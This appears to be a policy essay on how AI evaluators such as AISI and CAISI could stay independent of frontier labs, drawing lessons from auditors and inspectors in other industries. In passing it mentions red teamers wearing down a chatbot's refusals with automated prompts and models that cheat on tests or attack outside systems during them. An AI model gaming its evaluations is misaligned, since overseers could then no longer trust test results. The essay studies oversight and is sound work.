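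AISI and CAISI are already centrally funded, but no government assigns evaluators to labs at random. A lab that dislikes an evaluator can therefore decline the next test, much as a plant in Gujarat could hire another auditor. A scheme based on the Gujarat trial might make large labs pay into a fund, from which a public body would pay an approved evaluator for each major model. However, few organisations can test a frontier model well, and each one a lab admits adds to the risk that the lab's secrets will leak.

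Repeat checks would be easier to introduce. AISI could rerun a random sample of a private evaluator's tests on the same model, with the lab's consent. Evaluators would then know that AISI might catch a careless or generous result.

### Rotation and team make-up

Inspectors who return repeatedly to a site may miss problems even without a financial incentive to do so. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied almost 17,000 audits of working conditions at nearly 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried out the audits for firms that buy from those suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the team included someone who had audited the supplier before. They also reported fewer when the team was less experienced, less trained or all male, and when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer.

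Short and colleagues suggest two reasons why returning auditors find less. They tend to look again at whatever they noticed last time, and they may grow friendly with the managers. A supplier may also fix exactly what an auditor criticised and neglect everything else, so that the same auditor honestly finds less on the next visit. A new auditor would be useful in all three cases. But the study used existing records and did not assign auditors at random, so it is weaker evidence about causes than the Gujarat trial.

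*Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014) concluded that its results supported rotating auditors. It also found that training in auditing helped, while more formal education made no significant difference. An AI institute might therefore gain more from training its staff to run tests than from recruiting people with better degrees.

The old system in Gujarat had a three-year limit on auditors, but this did not keep them independent, because plants could replace one lenient auditor with another. Such a limit is more useful where the agency, not the firm, picks the next auditor.

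The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission chooses who replaces its resident inspectors. It has traditionally stationed them at each nuclear power plant and moved them after at most seven years. This limit is a compromise that gives inspectors time to learn a complicated plant without staying for a whole career. No experiment like the one in Gujarat appears to have tested it.

AI institutes have fewer people to rotate, and moving them has real drawbacks. American drug inspectors with recent practice found more serious breaches, and Australian nursing homes took criticism better from teams they already knew. AISI has not published a rule on how long a tester may work with one lab. It could keep a technical lead who knows the lab's systems and add at least one person to each test who has never worked with that lab. If the newcomer also wrote a first assessment before hearing the lead's opinion, AISI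 would get a fresh view at little expense.

### Public and private evaluators

Governments could leave much of the testing to private evaluators. Labs already commission groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular to work on particular dangers. But according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, there is little evidence that outsiders check whether a lab follows its own safety framework or runs its safety decisions properly.

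Private evaluators that labs select and pay are in much the same position as the auditors under Gujarat's old system. METR has tried to avoid part of the problem by not taking payment from labs for its evaluations, but it still needs their permission to test unreleased models.

Government evaluators can get secret intelligence about real attackers and don't have to win contracts from labs, but politicians can interfere with them. Wang (2026) reports in *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* that by the end of August 2026 the US Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, had removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy. The story is about the Census Bureau, another part of the department, and doesn't show that anyone changed a CAISI finding, but CAISI's staff may now have one fewer written rule to cite if someone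 tries to change one.

A larger budget would reduce CAISI's dependence on labs for expertise, though whoever provides the money could also cut it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes a draft bill by members of Congress Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would authorise $100 million for the centre, ten times its current allocation. In June 2026 lawmakers tried to amend a narrower bill in the House science committee to provide closer to that sum, but a procedural rule prevented them from formally introducing the amendments.

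A government would do better to have both a public and a private evaluator test the same model, because a politician who wants a result softened would have little influence over the private one, and the lab would have little over the tax-funded one. Disagreement between the two would also be informative, as it was when AISI and Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking. However, two evaluations take more of the lab's time, and both evaluators still need the lab's consent.

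### A third party in the room

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed another safeguard in their 1991 article on "tripartism". They saw that the conditions that help an agency and a firm cooperate, such as frequent contact and the expectation of meeting again, also make capture easier. They wanted a public interest group to have the right to see the information the regulator sees, take part in negotiations with the firm, and bring a case against the firm if the regulator would not.

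If a firm breaks a promise and a friendly inspector does nothing, under tripartism the group knows about the promise and can act itself, so the firm gains less by winning over the inspector. The firm might try to win over the group too, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted the role to be open to competition, allowing a tougher group to replace one that had become too friendly with the firm.

The idea rests more on theory than on measured results. It is also risky, because a group that wants to punish every breach could destroy the trust that makes firms willing to talk. In New South Wales, for example, pressure from the main mining union helped bring about the prosecutions that made mine managers guarded.

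No outside group has a permanent role in AISI's or CAISI's dealings with labs, but two kinds of organisation could take one. Research evaluators such as METR have the skill and already handle confidential models, but they depend on labs for access to other work. Hospitals, banks and the volunteers who maintain open-source software have a stronger reason to object to a weak safeguard because they would suffer from attacks involving a model, though most would need technical help to judge the safeguard.

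Secrecy is the harder problem, because neither labs nor security agencies would let a campaign group read detailed attack methods. A government could instead give a few security-cleared observers the right to read evaluators' reports to labs, see the labs' replies and tell Parliament or Congress if a serious warning went unanswered. The observers would not need to see the attack methods. AISI took a smaller step in this direction when it said it intended to have METR review its July 2026 testing accident, though that review would cover AISI's own conduct, not its dealings with labs.

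### Pressure from other labs

Firms sometimes police each other because one firm's accident can hurt them all. The political scientist Joseph Rees described the best-known example in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American electricity companies feared that another would turn the public against nuclear power. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants using teams that include staff from other companies.

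The institute grades each plant and keeps the reports confidential. Its president used to reveal the grades at a private meeting of the companies' chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant had to face colleagues whose own businesses were at risk. The grades also affected what companies paid for insurance.

This pressure could be slow. The institute criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but too little changed. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute condemned the company's management in 1988, and the top executives then left. Rees's account suggests that peer pressure works better with a government regulator behind it. But it covers only one industry, and official regulation grew stricter in the same years, so it cannot show how much of the later improvement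 came from the companies' own inspectors.

Frontier labs share some of this interest because a serious attack by one company's model could bring strict laws for all of them. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published results from tests of each other's public models, which shows that rivals can examine each other. The Frontier Model Forum publishes guidance on testing but has no inspectors to grade its members.

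Competition between labs makes a similar inspectorate harder to build. In the institute's early years, most electricity companies had a monopoly in their own area, so they lost no customers by teaching another company to run its reactor safely. Labs sell to the same customers, and a lab may gain business when a rival has to withdraw a model. Labs would also worry about showing unreleased work to a competitor's staff, and an agreement among them to delay products could break competition law.

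A voluntary pact could still reduce some risks. In September 2026 Trump asked leading companies to join one and carry out "tremendous self-policing". By November the administration had not said how it would monitor them, according to ABC News. Without inspections or a regulator prepared to step in, the pact would lack the two things that backed up peer pressure in the nuclear industry.

### Publishing results

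An evaluator that can publish is harder to silence. A lab or minister who wants a finding softened risks outsiders comparing the final report with the evidence. Publication also lets other researchers find mistakes. AISI regularly publishes results for named models, including some that embarrass labs, but it decides what to release and keeps dangerous details private.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June 2026 that the White House was reining in CAISI. People familiar with the matter said the administration had told the centre to stop issuing public reports on what leading models could do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

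The government does not appear to have published any such instruction. Two members of Congress wrote to officials about it, but both relied on press reports, so their letters do not confirm it. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked two White House officials on 26 June to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the commerce secretary why CAISI had been stopped from publishing assessments and why it had reportedly removed documents about its testing agreements with companies.

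The centre's own web pages are first-hand evidence of what it did next, and they show that it did not stop publishing altogether:

- CAISI (2026) published an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which it completed on 8 July. It used American models for comparison.
- Later that month it published a test of another Chinese model with AISI, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).
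- NIST lists later work under the centre's new name, including guidance on handling incidents during training and testing. It also lists a draft on measuring how much AI helps people to do dangerous tasks, open for comment until February 2027.

ABC News's statement that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad. The pages are consistent with a narrower rule that lets CAISI publish methods and assessments of Chinese models but not full reports on American ones, though they do not prove that such a rule exists. CAISI and AISI had already gone 18 months without a joint report on an American lab's model, so part of the gap in publishing began before June.

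Even the work on Chinese models seems to have narrowed. Khanna complained that CAISI no longer published findings on whether these models repeat propaganda or censor answers. CAISI was supposed to study this under the administration's own AI Action Plan and publish the results "as appropriate".

Some secrecy is sensible, because a report that a model can break into a certain kind of network may help attackers choose their tools, and officials may want to fix government systems first. But these are stronger reasons for withholding details or delaying a report than for publishing nothing about a whole country's models. Budd accepted the security concerns and still argued that published results help researchers and let businesses avoid insecure Chinese models. Published results on American models would help their buyers in the same way.

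Outsiders also cannot learn much about the other American testing channel, the voluntary framework that the June executive order created. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents on the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

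Publishing findings can cause problems even when they reveal nothing dangerous. Food inspectors in King County recorded fewer critical violations once restaurants had to display their ratings, and an AI evaluator might soften a finding that could damage a product launch. Labs may also share less if they expect every problem to become public. Both problems would shrink if AISI and CAISI promised in advance to publish a short verdict on every model they test before release, on a set date after the lab has had time to fix any weaknesses. Neither evaluator would then have to decide whether to embarrass a particular company, and readers would notice if a report were missing.

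### Outside audits and separate roles

Legislators can require some checks without giving a government the power to approve models. Illinois has gone furthest in the United States. SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028.

Policy experts had been asking for more outside scrutiny for some time. A report on frontier AI policy for California called third-party risk assessments essential, according to Inside Global Tech (*California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation*, 2025). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) called for rigorous third-party assessment of leading companies' safety and security practices.

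A tester finds out what a model can do, while an auditor can also check whether the lab kept its promises, for example by asking who approved a release and whether that person had seen the worst results. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* distinguishes three levels of audit. Findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways round its safeguards. Findings about security and monitoring last longer, and those about who makes decisions last longest.

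A yearly audit works better for checking a lab's decision-making than for checking its models. The paper estimated that major models came out about every 110 days, so a lab could release three between audits. Governments would still need somebody to test each important model on release.

An outside auditor is more independent than a lab's own audit staff, but giving it technical records increases the risk of a leak. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* favours a mix of the two, in which a chief auditor inside the company reports to the board and brings in outside specialists. That may work well for the board, but a government that relies on the results has more reason to worry that the company hired the specialists.

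In Illinois too, if labs choose and pay their auditors, as companies usually do with financial auditors, the Gujarat trial gives good reason to expect lenient reports. Assigning auditors to labs would be the stronger remedy. A cheaper remedy would be for the state to repeat a random sample of each auditor's checks and publish how often the results differ.

A different conflict arises when one official writes a standard and also decides who meets it, as the director of the NSA does under the June executive order. The Federation of American Scientists proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, which the Defense Department would name. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The division of roles would resemble the one the government uses to approve cloud services.

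These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not need money from labs. An extra assessor would add some time and expense. The proposal protects the process better from labs than from the government, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, and a centre that depended on the department for most of its work might hesitate to contradict the NSA. The federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to models, which would let outsiders check at least part of the process.

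California uses a looser division of roles. In *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe how the state's law, SB 53, lets labs design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence. Government bodies can then check the labs' claims. The report says that California still needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models.

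The report also shows how few people work in this field. By the time it came out, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic, another to the California agency that receives labs' incident reports, and one of its advisers to OpenAI. The list of authors disclosed all three moves. AISI and CAISI could make the same disclosures for the staff who work on each test, with almost no effort.

### The case for keeping testing voluntary

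Some of these remedies need a law, and a law could damage the informal exchanges that government testers already have with labs. Although a statute can require labs to hand over models and documents, it would be hard to require an engineer to mention something odd. If every remark could become evidence, lab staff might become as guarded as the mine managers in New South Wales.

Law also moves slowly. Singer and colleagues describe a dilemma in which acting early may lock in bad policy and acting late may leave people exposed to serious harm. A list of required tests written in 2024 would have barely covered models that cheat on tests or attack outside systems during them. Compulsory testing would also require many more testers than CAISI can hire with $10 million a year. If releases had to wait in a queue, small developers might suffer most, and companies that use AI to repair their own software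 would get better models later.

These are strong arguments against making every model wait for official approval, but weaker ones against requiring labs to give evaluators access. Voluntary testing depends on whether the lab is willing and, since June 2026, whether the White House is too, as AISI found when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. A lab's openness about weaknesses it wants to fix also doesn't show what it would do with a result that could stop a profitable release.

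A law could separate required access to models from technical conversations. It could require large labs to give evaluators each major model by a fixed date, with reduced safeguards and the lab's own test results, and punish only refusals or false statements. Technical conversations could stay informal and outside any prosecution, like the unminuted meetings where Australian mine engineers told inspectors about their problems.

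## How far do findings about other inspectors apply to AI evaluators?

Findings about other inspectors are a fairly good guide to how AI evaluators and labs will interpret vague standards and decide what to tell each other, but a poor guide to what an evaluator's threats will achieve. This is because AISI and CAISI cannot punish firms, whereas most other inspectors could. There is little direct evidence for testing the comparison. Researchers have interviewed AI testers, but nobody appears to have published a study that followed a government institute at work over months or years.

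### Interviews with AI testers

The most useful interviews are in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024). The institute, a British research body, spoke to 16 people around the start of 2024, when AISI had barely begun testing models before release. Four worked for AI developers and four for independent evaluators. Most of the rest were academics, and only one worked for a government body.

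Thirteen of the 16 interviewees agreed that a test can reveal a danger but cannot prove a model safe. Interviewees said access often depended on an evaluator's relationship with the company, and one warned that this could compromise independence. One independent evaluator feared that companies would pick the outsider they expected to give the best result, and another feared that companies could control what evaluators published. An interviewee from a developer said some companies avoided tests so that nobody could blame them for flaws found later.

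These worries are consistent with the Gujarat trial, in which auditors reported more honestly once plants stopped choosing and paying them. But the worries are mostly about private evaluators, who need a company's business in a way that AISI does not. Some interviewees also doubted that a company's own safety tests would ever lead it to do more than delay a project. So far they have been right, since the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 were all temporary.

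A year later, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten experts from companies, nonprofits and government bodies for *Audit Cards*. Several said that people judge an evaluator's quality informally, from its reputation and past work. Others said that good tests take time, which conflicts with a company's wish to release quickly. Staufer and colleagues also scored 20 published evaluation reports from 0 to 2 on how fully they explained their methods and context. The joint British and American reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 averaged about 1.2, compared with 0.9 for all 20. But both scored zero for explaining how the evaluators were chosen and paid and what terms they had agreed with the developer.

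Two larger interview studies cover red teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China, two of whom had worked on government projects. They concluded that resistance and inertia inside organisations made testing less effective. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or use collections of harmful prompts. Twenty saw their work as a search for any prompt that would make a model fail. The other two, whose background was in language processing, saw it as detecting content they had defined in advance as bad. A tester from each group could examine the same model and report different problems, much as food inspectors in King County did in the same kitchen.

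Fifteen of those 22 people were PhD students. Only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to talk. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how testers think than of how a government team deals with a frontier lab.

The nearest thing to an ethnography, a study based on watching people in their own setting, is a 2024 work by Ahmed and colleagues on the AI safety community. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes how they observed online forums, forecasting sites and prize competitions. They found close networks, shared jargon, a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk that members would come to think alike. Evaluators and labs' safety teams both recruit people interested in AI safety, so the findings give some support to the idea that evaluators may trust those teams too easily.

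### Accounts from inside AISI

Journalists have observed AISI more closely than academics have. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes the negotiations that followed the labs' promise of early access in 2023. British officials asked for the models' weights. The labs refused, because the weights were their most valuable property and other governments might then ask for them too. Officials found they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, so they dropped the request. They privately admitted that asking for the weights had been a mistake, and concluded that keeping the labs friendly mattered far more than pressing them.

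The two sides then compromised on secrecy. The labs agreed not to keep logs of AISI's tests or make individual testers identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models. The testers asked about harmless viruses instead, since a model that can plan an advanced experiment with a harmless virus could also plan one with a dangerous virus. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, told TIME, "We want to preserve our relationships with labs". He said this was hard to avoid when testing was purely voluntary.

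In May 2026 a reporter watched four AISI experts wear down a chatbot's refusals with thousands of automated prompts. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute had roughly 100 employees, who received no information about how labs trained their best models. The leader of the red team said that companies try to fix the problems it finds and "report something back to us". But hosts choose what a reporter sees, and an attack on a chatbot is easier to show than an argument with a lab over a draft.

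Staff have also written about their own work. In a 2024 post for AISI, Irving called the move from a lab a relief, because safety research at a lab also speeds up AI development. In *Reflections on AISI*, written before leaving to start a nonprofit, Irving praised the institute as "so uniformly filled with people taking AI seriously". That suggests a strong shared purpose, which should make staff reluctant to hide a danger but could also make them slow to question one another. Christina Knight, a former official at the US institute, gave Lawfare an account that is mostly about the institute's founding.

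### How the differences change the predictions

River officers could prosecute, and even their bluffs relied on that power. AI evaluators can't, so bargaining over anything expensive should favour the lab more than the field studies suggest, as it did over the weights. The lack of penalties may also make labs more willing to talk to evaluators, since mine managers in New South Wales stopped talking once they feared prosecution. Labs can also punish testers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. A government evaluator has little reason to fear a lawsuit, but it can lose access.

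Evaluators also deal with far fewer firms. The officials Lipsky studied took shortcuts because they had too many cases. Caseload should explain less of what AISI does, although short deadlines can also lead to shortcuts. Each relationship matters more, because an evaluator shut out by one of five labs loses a fifth of its work, far more than an inspector loses by falling out with one of a thousand factories. Australian agencies that oversaw few firms used fewer formal sanctions, so evaluators will probably be more accommodating than most of the inspectors researchers have studied.

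Models change within weeks, so past decisions are less useful to AI evaluators. English officers built up a fairly clear standard from earlier cases because one farm's waste was much like another's. An evaluator may learn little from a decision about one model that applies to the next, which can have new abilities and different safeguards. Standards will probably stay unsettled for longer, so evaluators will depend more on the lab to tell them what has changed. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments of AI cover a system at a single point in time, and that companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders access again. A lab's record of honesty will probably remain useful for longer than its test results, provided the same people stay in charge.

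Inspectors can sample a river or count injuries, but AI evaluators have no settled measure of harm. A score shows what a model did in a test, but nobody can say precisely how much real danger an extra ten points represents. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports little consensus on how outsiders should assess models or what anyone should do about the results. OpenAI and Anthropic have complained that British and American tests are not standardised, according to Raconteur. The lack of a settled measure makes Black's account of regulatory conversations more relevant to AI, because people have to resolve by discussion the questions they cannot answer by measurement. It also makes leniency harder to detect, even for the evaluators themselves. They should disagree less about the facts of a test, such as whether a model broke into a network, than about whether the network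 was defended well enough for the result to matter.

Other inspectors can face public protest, as they did when a New York bar was cited for raw egg white. Secrecy removes this check on AI evaluators, because few outsiders would hear of a judgement about a model. For example, nobody had reported that AISI tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its release until TIME revealed it. We should therefore expect evaluators and labs to come to interpret a standard in a shared way that outsiders find hard to challenge.

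Finally, the government that pays the evaluators also buys from the labs and promotes their industry. TIME put the value of Britain's AI economy at £5.8 billion in 2023 and argued that ministers had reason not to antagonise the companies behind its growth. State bank examiners who cared about their local economy were more lenient than federal ones, so promoting the industry should make AI evaluators more lenient too. Buying from the labs could have the opposite effect, because a department that plans to use a model in public services wants to know how easily someone could attack it and should welcome a harsh report on its security. The pressure to be lenient is probably strongest when a finding suggests that a model should not be on sale.

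### Which industry is most like AI testing?

The four industries below run from most to least like AI testing:

| Industry | Main likeness | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Aircraft certification | Officials judge a new product before release, and its few makers understand it far better | Designs last for decades, and crashes give a clear measure of failure |
| 2. Bank supervision | Officials judge a changing business largely from its own records, and keep most findings confidential | Examiners oversee a whole firm continuously and can order it to change |
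| 3. Nuclear plants | A few operators run complex technology that could cause a rare disaster | Each plant stays in one place, and engineers understand its physics well |
| 4. Local pollution control | Officials and firms negotiate what an unclear rule requires | Officers visit many small sites and can measure what comes out of the pipe |

Aircraft certification is the closest comparison because officials there also have to decide whether to believe a maker's account of a product that nobody has yet used widely. Bank supervision is a close second, and someone interested mainly in regulatory capture could reasonably put it first, because banks are more like labs than aircraft makers are in how fast their products change and how little outsiders learn. Nuclear inspectors face equally serious dangers, but operators can't replace their reactors every few months, as labs do their models.

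Pollution control is the least similar of the four industries to AI, even though its officers faced the vaguest rules, because most of their work involved small firms and simple equipment. These officers are still a better model than nuclear inspectors for predicting how officials bargain when nobody has defined what is safe enough. Unfortunately, some of the closest observation of inspectors comes from pollution control. Officials in all four industries also have legal powers that AISI and CAISI lack, so findings from even the most similar industry will overstate evaluators' power.

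### The limits of watching inspectors

Ethnographers usually study a few places closely. Hawkins followed officers in two English water authorities, Gunningham and Sinclair visited 13 mines, and Huising and Silbey studied one university. None of them could show that other places worked the same way. Much of the classic work also describes Britain or the United States around 1980, when firms employed fewer compliance lawyers and inspectors kept their records on paper.

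Researchers need permission to watch officials, which probably biases what they see. An agency proud of its work is more likely to grant access, and officials may behave better when a researcher is watching. Over two years a researcher can also come to see the job as the officials do, much as bank examiners can come to think like bankers. Interviewers face a milder version of this problem. For example, the Ada Lovelace Institute thanked officials from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, AISI's parent department, for commenting on drafts of its report. This is normal practice and doesn't show that the officials changed its findings.

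The evidence on outcomes is even weaker. Hawkins could describe how an officer and a farmer reached a deal, but not how much cleaner the river would have been if the officer had prosecuted. Researchers need a controlled trial like the one in Gujarat to learn that.

### Does this kind of evidence predict anything?

A few old cases from other industries can't support numerical predictions about AI. For example, we can't work out how often AISI will criticise a lab from the share of polluters that Hawkins's officers prosecuted.

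Field studies can show how a process works and under what conditions, which supports testable predictions about AISI. If officials who can't impose penalties avoid confrontation, AISI would give way when a lab firmly refuses something valuable, as it did when it was refused model weights. If close contact makes officials keep embarrassing findings quiet, AISI would have withheld its results on GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks, but it published them. Each prediction was checked against only one case, which is a weak test.

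A prediction is also more reliable when different methods support it. Hutter saw inspectors adjust rules to each firm, and the King County trial later confirmed that inspectors often disagree. That finding should transfer well to AI because it depends on people applying vaguely worded rules, not on a particular technology or penalty. Findings about the effect of threats should transfer worst.

Field studies of other inspectors are least helpful when two processes have opposite effects. The lack of penalties may make labs more open but evaluators more timid. No study of mine or river inspectors can establish which effect is larger in AI testing; that would require observing an institute.

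### A field study of an institute

AISI would be the better place to start, because it publishes more than CAISI and its leadership has been steadier. Its staff of roughly 100 is small enough for two researchers to get to know. They would need about 18 months. If each lab releases a major model about every 110 days, they could follow about five releases per lab and see whether a disagreement over one model affected the next.

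The researchers should watch the people who negotiate access, the testers, and the managers who approve reports. The most revealing meetings would be those where AISI and a lab agree what to test, testers decide how serious a finding is, or someone answers a lab's comments on a draft. The researchers should also interview the lab's staff and officials in AISI's parent department. Observation would pick up habits that testers no longer notice, and interviews would bring out the testers' reasons. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues based their questions on each person's published work, so that people would be less likely to idealise it. Researchers at AISI could base their questions on its test records.

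Four comparisons of records would be particularly useful:

- The report that AISI drafted before it had the model, against the final version.
- AISI's private report to the lab, against the lab's system card and AISI's own public post.
- What the lab disclosed before the test, against what testers found and what emerged after release.
- Reports on models from partner labs, against reports on models that AISI downloaded without anyone's permission. If AISI used gentler words for equally serious findings about its partners, that would be evidence of leniency.

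The researchers could add a small experiment in which two testers grade the same transcripts separately, as King County's inspectors did in restaurants. They could also decide before a test what result would change the next step, an idea from the French national institute described in AISI's July 2026 post on international practice. Later, they could check whether such a result did change the next step.

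Secrecy would rule out some of this. Even researchers with security clearance could not publish attack methods or anything drawn from intelligence, and they might have to leave the room during classified tests. A lab could also keep them out of its calls with AISI. The labs that agreed to take part would probably be those with the best relations with the institute. Hiding names would offer little protection, because readers could identify a lab from the date and abilities of its model. Waiting a year before publishing would work better, since most commercial secrets would be out of date by then.

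AISI and the labs would want to read the manuscript before publication. They should be able to remove dangerous or confidential details but not change the conclusions, and everyone should agree on this before the work starts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends similar terms for evaluators who work inside labs, and warns that a developer with too much control over the evaluators' notes could undermine their independence. AISI could undermine the independence of researchers who worked in its offices in the same way.

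Delay could also leave a study describing arrangements that have already ended. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that AISI's mandate shifted twice in 15 months. The researchers could give AISI short private reports during the study, but AISI might then change the behaviour they had come to observe.
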